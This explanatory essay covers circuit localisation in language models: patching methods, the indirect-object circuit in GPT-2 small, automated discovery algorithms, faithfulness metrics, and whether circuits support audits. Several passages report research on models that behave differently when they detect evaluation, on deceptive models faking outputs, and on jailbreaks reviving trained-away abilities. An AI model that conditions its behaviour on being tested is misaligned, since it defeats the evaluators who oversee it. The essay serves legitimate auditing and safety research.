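# Circuit localisation in auditing and debugging language models, and the limits of circuit-level explanation

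## What a circuit is and how one is found

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a score to every possible next word. Training sets the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, but nobody writes down the procedure they carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out this procedure in terms a person can follow. Much of this research concerns circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model that, according to the researchers who identified it, produces one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject or recalling which country a capital belongs to.

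Localisation means finding the part of a model on which a behaviour depends. Reliable localisation would make it easier for auditors to learn whether a model has unwanted behaviours or aims and what causes them. It would also help developers debug a model by tracing a known wrong output to its cause and correcting it. Researchers disagree about whether circuits reliably show which mechanism produces a behaviour, largely because circuits are found mostly by disturbing a model and observing what changes, and a disturbed model may work differently from an intact one.

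### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes what happens next, and circuit research mostly follows its description. The vector at each token position is a shared channel called the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream after a layer is the sum of its previous value and the outputs of that layer's components.

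Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" from that position and each earlier one. Where the two match well, the head attends to the key's position, taking a "value" from it and writing a transformed copy into the stream at the current position. The other components, MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons), work on one position at a time and transform what the stream already holds there. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

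Since every output goes into a sum, the input to any component is the total of all earlier components' outputs. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers have studied most, was released by OpenAI in 2019 and has 12 layers of 12 heads each, which is tiny by present standards. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in its graph.

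A circuit is a subgraph of a model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write the model as a graph $G = (N, E)$ of nodes and edges, and a circuit as $C = (N_C, E_C)$, where $N_C$ is a subset of $N$ and $E_C$ a subset of $E$. The definition doesn't fix the size of a node, which can be a whole layer, a head, a single neuron, or a learned feature in an attribution graph, a newer kind of map drawn for one output on one prompt. Researchers call this choice the granularity of the circuit. They also have to define the behaviour they are studying, in practice by choosing a set of prompts and a number that measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour on them.

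### A task and its measure

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues. They prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". They named the task indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". A simple rule for solving it is to list the names in the sentence, cross out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

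Their measure is the logit difference, also called the margin: the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the competing one, here

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}).$$

A positive value means that the model rates Mary as more likely than John. Because probabilities grow exponentially with logits, a difference of $d$ makes Mary $e^d$ times as likely as John. Over 100,000 such sentences, the average difference was 3.56, or a factor of about 35, and the model rated the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because many other words can follow "to". The logit difference ignores them. It also cancels out anything that raises the logits of both names equally, such as a component that detects only that some name should come next. This helps isolate the choice between Mary and John, but the resulting circuit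 doesn't explain why the model produces a name at all.

### Removing and replacing components

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative, and then measuring how far the logit difference falls. They make an assumption when they choose the replacement.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, on the assumption that zero means "no information", which training does not guarantee. Later components may depend on the usual average output as a kind of constant, so zeroing even an irrelevant head can disrupt them. Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation and got noisy results.

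Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of texts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of texts determines what information is lost. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the IOI templates but with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar and removes the repeated name. An average over IOI sentences would still have carried the fact that one name occurs twice, which is half of what the model needs to solve the task. They also took a separate average for each template, because the fifth word may be a verb in one template and a name in another. Mean ablation still assumes that the rest of the model can handle an average of real outputs, even if no text ever produces that average.

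Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another real prompt. The component actually produces the replacement values, although the mixture of activations from two prompts may never occur naturally. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer resampling to replacing outputs with zeros or averages because more interpretability projects had used it. The method assumes that the second prompt differs from the first in the property under study and in little else. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of". The swap exposes components that handle the two people. Components that register "the answer is a country" do the same thing on both prompts, so the experiment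 cannot detect them, however important they are.

Copying activations between runs is called activation patching, and it works in both directions. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
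3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean value.

If "Paris" comes back in the third run, the component carries information that matters for the answer. With the logit difference (LD) as the measure, they report the effect as the share of the lost margin that the patch restores:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

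A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a value of 1 that it brought back the whole margin.

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run is called denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run is called noising, and it tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two tests can give different results. Suppose components A and B both feed into C. If C needs both inputs, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds A and B, but restoring only one of them has no effect. If either input is enough for C, restoring A or B brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A changes nothing because B still works. Noising components one at a time therefore misses those that can substitute for each other.

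The choice of corruption also affects what an experiment can find. In the IOI sentence, changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the roles of the two names, which helps locate where the model represents the indirect object. Changing it to a third name removes the repetition, so the experiment finds the parts of the model that depend on it. Some researchers use a cruder method, adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, which Zhang and Nanda found can mislead. Under noise, one head in the first layer of GPT-2 small appeared to harm performance on IOI, although on ordinary prompts it helps by detecting the repeated name.

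Ordinary patching has one more shortcoming, which is that a change to one head alters everything downstream. The experimenter sees the total effect and cannot tell whether the head wrote to the output directly or acted through other heads. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate the two. To measure the direct influence of a head $h$ on some receiver, which can be the logits or the input of another head, they proceed as follows:

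1. Run the model on the IOI sentence and on its three-name counterpart, and store all activations from both.
2. Run the IOI sentence again with every attention head frozen at its stored value, except $h$, which takes its value from the three-name sentence. Record what the receiver would now get.
3. Run the IOI sentence a last time with only the receiver's input changed to the recorded value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

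Freezing the other attention heads blocks every path from $h$ that passes through one of them. The MLP layers stay unfrozen, so a "direct" path here can pass through them but not through another attention head.

When Zhang and Nanda patched whole heads one at a time on this task and measured the logit difference, they detected only one of the three heads that write the answer. They concluded that recovering the full circuit requires path patching and a good deal of manual inspection.

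### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. In the table, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with heads and layers both numbered from zero.

| Group | Heads | Active at | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | copy information about the preceding "John" |
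| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | attend to "went" and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | contribute little until the name movers are gone |

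The first step in the computation happens at the second "John". Duplicate token heads at that position attend back to the first "John" and write to the residual stream that the token has occurred before and at which position.

The same information also arrives by a longer route. Previous token heads copy a trace of the first "John" onto the next word, "went". Induction heads at the second "John" use this trace to attend to "went", then write a signal of their own. In other settings, induction heads continue repeated text. If the sequence A B has appeared, they raise the score of B when A appears again. Here the model uses them to point to a position, which their usual behaviour would not have suggested.

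At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) attend to the second "John" and collect these signals. Their output feeds into the queries of the name movers and turns attention away from "John", so the name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The negative name movers work against the regular name movers by lowering the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces its training loss when it is wrong. The researchers included the backup name movers in the circuit only because these heads took over when the regular name movers were removed, an early case of self-repair.

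The researchers worked backward from the output to the input. They path-patched from every head to the logits and found three heads whose corruption sharply reduced the logit difference and two whose corruption raised it. They then looked for the heads that feed the queries of those three, and kept tracing back toward the input in this way. At each step they checked the suspected role separately. For the name movers, they took the residual stream at a name's position, passed it through the part of the head that determines what the head writes, and looked at which tokens scored highest. The original name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.

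For the S-inhibition heads they asked what the signal consists of: the name "John", or the place where "John" first stood. They patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences that changed the name, the position or both. A simple sum fits the resulting logit differences, with an average error of 7% of the normal value:

$$LD \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 when the position signal is the original and −1 when it is reversed. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is defined the same way for the name, with 0 for an unrelated name. Position has more than twice the effect of identity. With both signals reversed, the logit difference fell to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". This is a much more demanding test than showing that a head matters, because the researchers could predict which way the answer should flip.

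The evidence for some parts of the account is weaker. Wang and colleagues say they lacked time for some checks of the duplicate token and induction heads, including a close look at the weights. They also confined the circuit to attention heads, because only heads move information between positions. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them at once lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The 26-head circuit therefore shows how information about the names moves through the model, but the heads depend on other components that the account doesn't explain.

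### From manual search to algorithms

All this took a team of researchers a great deal of patching and inspection for one behaviour in one small model. Conmy and colleagues observed that most circuit studies follow three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour with a dataset and a measure, decide how fine-grained the graph should be, and patch repeatedly to remove the parts of the graph that the behaviour does not need. Their algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the third step.

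ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it takes the incoming edges one by one, replaces what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt, and runs the model. It then measures how far the new output probabilities are from those of the full model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge permanently, and later tests run without it. Otherwise the edge stays. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

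Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small correctly continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was worse at finding components that work against the behaviour. On IOI, it missed the negative name movers when it optimised the logit difference, and recovered them with the KL divergence only at very small thresholds. The results also depended heavily on the choice of measure and corrupted prompts.

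The other problem is cost. ACDC needs a fresh run of the model for every edge it tests, and larger models have more edges as well as slower runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, got around this with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of patching every edge without patching any of them. It builds on an approximation that Neel Nanda had published earlier that year. If $L$ is the measure of the behaviour and $e$ the activation that an edge carries, then

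$$L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid e = e_{\text{corr}}) - L(x_{\text{clean}}) \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

The left side is the change in $L$ that activation patching measures when the edge carries its corrupted value and the model otherwise runs on the clean prompt. The right side multiplies the change in the edge's value by the gradient, the rate at which $L$ responds to very small changes in that value. Suppose the activation were a single number that goes from 2 to 5, and $L$ rises by 0.4 per unit at the starting point. The estimate is then 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, even if the slope of $L$ changes between 2 and 5. One backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients in training, gives the gradients for all edges, so the whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass however many edges there are. EAP then ranks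 the edges by the absolute value of their scores, so that harmful components count as well as helpful ones, and keeps the top $k$.

EAP estimates real patching effects rather poorly. Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between estimated and measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) on a small model that completes Python documentation. Yet EAP recovered circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.Identifying a circuit only requires ranking the important edges near the top, which a crude score can do. Syed and colleagues caution that the hand-found circuits they used as the reference are imperfect.

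The straight-line estimate fails most clearly when $L$ is nearly flat around the clean activation but drops sharply further along. The gradient is then near zero, so EAP scores an important edge as irrelevant. KL divergence is an extreme case because an undisturbed model has zero divergence from itself, which is the lowest possible value. The gradient is therefore zero for every edge, and EAP cannot use that measure.

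Hanna and colleagues addressed this by borrowing integrated gradients, an older technique for judging which input words matter to a prediction. Their method, EAP-IG, samples the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt and averages the results. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

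where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $x$ and $x'$ are the token vectors of those prompts, and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. Each step feeds the model a blend of the two prompts, which is possible with vectors though not with words. An edge whose influence is invisible at the clean end can show up somewhere along the way. Five steps proved enough, so the method costs at most about five times as much as EAP.

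Hanna and colleagues then judged the circuits by faithfulness, meaning how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour. Over six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG with the task's own measure did as well as EAP or better. The gap was widest on subject–verb agreement, where EAP often selected heads with no edges leading into them. After the researchers removed these heads, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty. On IOI, neither method matched actual patching. With the logit difference as the measure, both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits found by patching soon passed 0.8.

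These methods are still in everyday use. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared them in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They found EAP-IG the best on average, while actually patching every edge took too much compute as the models grew. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. Rai and colleagues (2026) ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with IOI among their tasks. They describe the usual procedure as scoring every edge on each prompt, averaging the scores over the dataset, and keeping the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a chosen level of faithfulness, generally 80% or more.

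## The argument that localisation supports auditing, debugging and trust

The practical case for localising circuits predates the algorithms for doing it. When Elhage and colleagues described transformers mathematically in 2021, developers and users were still discovering what models could do, including harmful things, years after the models were trained. They proposed to reverse-engineer a model into something a person can read, as a programmer might do with a complicated binary, a program in machine instructions. If that succeeded, researchers might explain current safety problems more systematically, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built. Elhage and colleagues called their own results, which covered toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, very preliminary.

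Later reviews expanded on this motive. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) compare testing a model by its outputs to behaviourist psychology, which studied behaviour and treated the mind as a black box. They want a full account of the model's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, and expect it to help researchers erase sensitive information, notice new abilities before they fully appear, and screen for deceptive behaviour. They also warn that people who overrate the methods may trust systems they shouldn't.

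*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. By this definition, a circuit can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Monitoring for a single kind of behaviour may require understanding the model on a narrow range of tasks, while proving mathematically how the model behaves may require understanding it on all of them.

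### Four things an auditor may want

Suppose a company sorts job applications with a language model, and the model rejects a qualified applicant whose letter mentions a career break. An auditor could want a circuit for any of four purposes.

| Aim | What has to be true | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the rejection | On this application, certain components turned the mention of the break into a lower score | Those components were responding to something else, such as the applicant's age |
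| Predict new decisions | The same components do the same on applications that nobody has tried | A differently worded letter affects the score through other components |
| Repair the fault | Changing those components removes the penalty and leaves the model's other work intact | The changed model penalises the break by another route, or gets worse at something else |
| Certify that the fault is absent | No part of the model penalises a break on any application it could receive | One application on which it does |

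Each aim requires more to be true of the model than the one above it. An explanation covers one past run, and it can be correct even if the next letter takes a different path through the network. To predict the model's behaviour, the auditor has to extend the explanation to future runs.

Developers can fix a fault without identifying a circuit, by training the model on corrected examples and checking the result. But Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that such training can leave the underlying cause in place, and that tracing a flaw to particular components allows a more targeted change. If developers expect a change to work because of what they know about the circuit, they must be able to predict what the altered model will do, as well as explain the current one. They must also know what else the altered components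 were for.

Certification goes further than describing a mechanism, because the auditor claims that no such mechanism exists in any part of the model, for any input in scope.

### The argument in premises

Most of the published motivation fits one argument:

1. A model's outputs alone do not settle what causes them.
2. A small part of the model carries the behaviour in question.
3. Researchers can identify that part.
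4. What they identify still holds in the conditions that matter to the auditor.

*Conclusion:* by inspecting that part, an auditor can support claims about the model.

The value of the conclusion depends on what "the conditions that matter" are. For explaining one output, they are one prompt and the model as it ran. For prediction, they include untested inputs, and for repair, they include the model after the change. The argument does not support certification, because its four premises are only about the circuit. All four can be true while another part of the model, inactive on every prompt the researchers tried, produces the same behaviour on other inputs.

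### Do outputs settle the cause?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, give a clean example of two networks with the same answers and different causes. They trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, which is like telling the time on a clock with 59 hours. The networks learned to represent each number as a point on a circle. A standard one-layer transformer then added the two angles, as one would with a clock hand. A variant with its attention held constant took the midpoint between the two points instead, and worked out which slice of the circle it fell in, hence "Pizza". For inputs $a$ and $b$, the two methods score a candidate answer $c$ as follows, where $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

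$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$\text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Both scores are highest when $c$ is the correct sum. The extra factor in Pizza is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't change which one scores highest unless it is zero. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, $w$ is 30°, and both 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 come to 1. Clock gives the answer 1 a score of 1 in both cases. Pizza gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are further apart on the circle and their midpoint is nearer the centre. When the two numbers are exactly opposite each other, every candidate scores zero, and the Pizza network compensates by combining several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

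An auditor cannot tell the networks apart from their answers alone, but can do so from their scores, without opening either network. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score for the right answer varies among pairs of numbers that are equally far apart, relative to its variation over all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. So the example supports premise 1 only for an auditor who records only the answers. The example also depends on what counts as a different cause. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level, in which groups of neurons respond to regularly spaced numbers and together identify the sum.

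*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that no amount of testing could tell apart. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network, which came out of an open-ended evolutionary search, draws a skull. The other was trained by ordinary gradient descent to draw exactly the same skull. Their internal representations were radically different, and changing weights in the evolved kind of network varied the picture in far more meaningful ways. This difference is irrelevant to someone who only wants to predict the picture, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to alter it.

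Nobody can list every input to a language model, so there the question is what a finite test leaves open. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of statistical identification. Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be two hypotheses about how a model behaves across all situations, one harmless and one not. A test cannot separate them if

$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D)$$

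for every body of results $D$ that the test could produce. Santos-Grueiro proves that such pairs exist when the test is finite, the evaluator sees only behaviour, and the model can respond to signs that it is being tested. The signs needn't be conclusive, and the model needn't have any plan to deceive. Overfitting to the style of test prompts has the same effect.

To show that this can happen, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply fully when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. The implicit prompts, which are themselves a behavioural test, exposed the difference. A better test can catch any particular model of this kind, but the theorem rules out a finite test that catches all of them. Santos-Grueiro states that behavioural tests remain informative.

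Several writers think better tests are the right response anyway. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits should require at least black-box access, in which an auditor only sends inputs and reads outputs. Black-box results necessarily reflect how the system behaves in practice, because they are samples of that behaviour. An account of a circuit may be unfaithful to that behaviour, so researchers have to check it before anyone should believe it. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) goes further and argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it.

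Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think that looking inside models was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The argument was that a sophisticated deceptive model could produce whatever outputs its overseers hoped for, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda calls this argument an "isolated demand for rigor" because it holds outputs to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. The post lists ways to strengthen black-box tests, such as reading the model's written reasoning, or editing it so that the model proceeds as though it had concluded that nobody was testing it. Auditors can also question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies, or stage situations that tempt the model to misbehave.

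These replies limit the use of premise 1 but don't refute it, because it is true of any test that auditors can actually run on a language model. Since outputs leave the cause open, auditors have a reason to look for more evidence, but they still need to show that internal evidence helps. Nanda thinks it adds a partly independent signal to a collection of imperfect checks. Experiments are needed to find out how much it adds in practice, and *AuditBench* (2026), for example, compares auditing techniques on models with deliberately hidden behaviours.

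### What the other premises assume

Premise 2 is an uncertain empirical claim. Some results favour it. For example, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm found a tiny circuit for completing a range of years. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses a finding by the interpretability company Goodfire that removing the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations raised a model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. But a model can use few neurons at a time without keeping each behaviour in a separate place. Sharkey and colleagues raise the possibility that pieces of knowledge belong to large, overlapping mechanisms. It would be worse for localisation if, as Kumar and colleagues suggest, ordinary training splits a single concept into redundant pieces that the network uses in different contexts. They saw this in their picture networks and offer it only as a hypothesis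 about large models. If the hypothesis is true, a circuit found in one context would cover only one of the pieces.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components overlap heavily between tasks, while circuits made of neurons vary from one example to the next. Either result makes it harder to say that researchers have found the one part responsible for a behaviour.

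Identification, the subject of premise 3, can also go wrong in ways that are hard to spot. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited the weights of a 2-billion-parameter model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then looked for learned features whose role in the attribution graph had changed. Many of these features fit the edit. For example, one that responds to "Louvre Museum in Paris" disappeared, and one that responds to "in Rome, Italy" took its place. But one flagged feature turned up in 12 of the 25 edits they compared, across unrelated facts, so they suspect that it reflects the editing procedure rather than anything about the Eiffel Tower. They would not have had this evidence if they had examined only one edit.

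The problem with premise 4 starts with the definition of a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues call a subset of a model a circuit if keeping it recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on a task "under a specified intervention and evaluation procedure". A circuit in this sense depends on the prompts, ablation method and measure used to identify it, and an auditor's conditions will usually differ in at least one of these. Users write prompts that don't fit the templates, and a repair changes the network itself, so components that contributed little before may start to contribute more, as Wang and colleagues' backup name movers do.

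The post by testingthewaters proposes checking whether an explanation applies beyond the prompts it was based on by asking if it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. It recommends trying this on nonsense text, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt itself. Problems are likely to appear on such inputs, which are very different from the sentence templates used in circuit research.

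### Why absence is the hardest thing to certify

Even if researchers identified with certainty the circuit through which a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, they would know why it refuses but not whether it lacks the knowledge. Casper and colleagues describe how harmful abilities that developers have tried to train away come back under jailbreaks, or after further training on a small number of examples. During an ordinary refusal, the components behind such an ability may do nothing measurable, in which case an experimenter who ablates them will see no change. A circuit is evidence only about what the model uses on the prompts under study, so it can't establish that an ability is absent, which would require evidence about everything the model could use.

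Outputs don't supply that evidence either. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot guarantee that there are none without further assumptions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same complaint about jailbreaks in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), writing that they can be discovered only by trial. He hoped that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge a model has.

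Auditors may be able to support some claims that a model lacks a behaviour without finding a circuit. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who worries that a model will tailor its answers to a user's politics. The auditor trains a classifier to tell from the model's internal activations whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the difference, and a model that doesn't represent a user's politics cannot tailor its answers to them. This is better evidence than a large number of even-handed answers. It still depends on which conversations the auditor tested and on the classifier, which may miss information that is present in a form it cannot read.

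For broader claims, Sharkey and colleagues discuss enumerative safety, in which researchers would divide the whole network into components and identify every one. Even rough descriptions might then be enough to see that no component has to do with, say, bioweapons, and so to predict that the model probably can't give instructions for making them. This requires a complete list of components, whereas a circuit by design leaves out most of the network. Formal proof would provide stronger support, but Sharkey and colleagues place proofs about large general models well beyond current methods. They report that researchers have, with great difficulty, proved bounds on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer on an artificial task. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explains his team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to more immediately practical work.

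In an earlier post, Nanda responds to any claim that a model contains no circuit for deception by asking, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?", and then asks whether understanding 90% of the model would be enough, or 99%, or 99.99%. A commenter suggested that researchers who understand 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with whatever they might have missed in it. The claim that there is no deception circuit would then apply to a new model built from the explained parts rather than to the original. This might be worthwhile if the new model were still capable enough to be useful.

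Another commenter accepted the principle but doubted that the field was close to achieving it, estimating that the best existing explanations account for 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of a model they address. There was also an objection to the word "understand". Researchers may have a label for each component, but the rebuilt model runs on the components' exact numerical values, which can carry information that the labels omit.

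## Faithfulness: whether a circuit reproduces the model, including its mistakes

Before relying on a circuit for any purpose, an auditor has to check that it behaves like the model it came from. The usual way is to ablate everything outside the circuit, run what remains on the task's prompts, and compare its average margin with that of the intact model. A model may lean towards one answer even when researchers have ablated every component, so they measure the margin of this "empty circuit" too and subtract it. The result is normalised faithfulness:

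$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{empty}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{empty}}}$$

Each $m$ is a margin averaged over the prompts. Suppose that on IOI the intact model has an average margin of 3.5, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit under test 2.9. Then $F = (2.9 - 0.5)/(3.5 - 0.5) = 0.8$. Without subtracting the empty circuit's margin, the circuit under test would score 0.83, and the empty circuit would score 0.14 instead of 0.

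A value of 1 means that the averages match, but $F$ can exceed 1. If the circuit's margin were 4.1, $F$ would be 1.2. This happens easily because models contain components that lower the score of the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. A circuit that omits them can favour "Mary" more strongly than the model does, which makes it better at the task but less accurate as a description of the model.

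An average can also hide disagreement on individual prompts. Suppose the model's margins on four prompts are 4, 4, 4 and −1, and the circuit's are 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 0.5. Both average 2.75, so $F$ is exactly 1, even though the model gets the fourth prompt wrong and the circuit gets it right.

### How the score depends on the experiment

For some years researchers reported faithfulness as though it were a property of the circuit alone. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much it also depends on the experiment. They identified six choices that an experimenter has to make:

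- the granularity of the graph
- whether to replace a component's whole output, what it sends along one edge, or what travels along one complete path
- the replacement value
- the token positions at which to replace it
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

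Miller and colleagues' main case was the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovers 87% of the model's margin, a plain ratio with no correction for the empty circuit. They had described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads, which keeps every connection between the remaining heads, including those outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose substantially. When they also distinguished token positions, as the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%. This version of the test most closely matches Wang and colleagues' claim. Ignoring token positions lowered the scores. Ablating with resampled activations also gave lower scores than ablating with averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. The scores also depended on the order of the names in the sentence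 and the number of sentences used to compute each average.

The 87% figure is the circuit's average margin divided by the model's. Averaging the ratios for individual prompts instead gives a much higher number. If the model's margin on a prompt is only 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit recovers 10,000% of the model's margin. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and scores on more ordinary prompts also varied a lot, with an interquartile range of up to 50%. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and recommended reporting the worst case along with the average.

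They found similar problems with a circuit that Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had identified by hand in 2023. The circuit, in a four-layer model without MLPs, predicts the next argument name in a Python function's docstring, the documentation written inside its code. Heimersheim and Janiak had tested it by resampling whole heads. Resampling edges instead lowered the score, while replacing edges with averages raised it. Keeping each head only at the positions where the circuit is supposed to use it also lowered the score by a large amount, which suggests that the model's computation at other positions is important. On IOI, the same restriction had raised the score.

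*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports $F$ for the two hand-found circuits under different ablations. The IOI circuit scored 0.956 when ablated activations were replaced with averages and 0.644 when they were resampled. The Docstring circuit scored 1.017 and 0.765.

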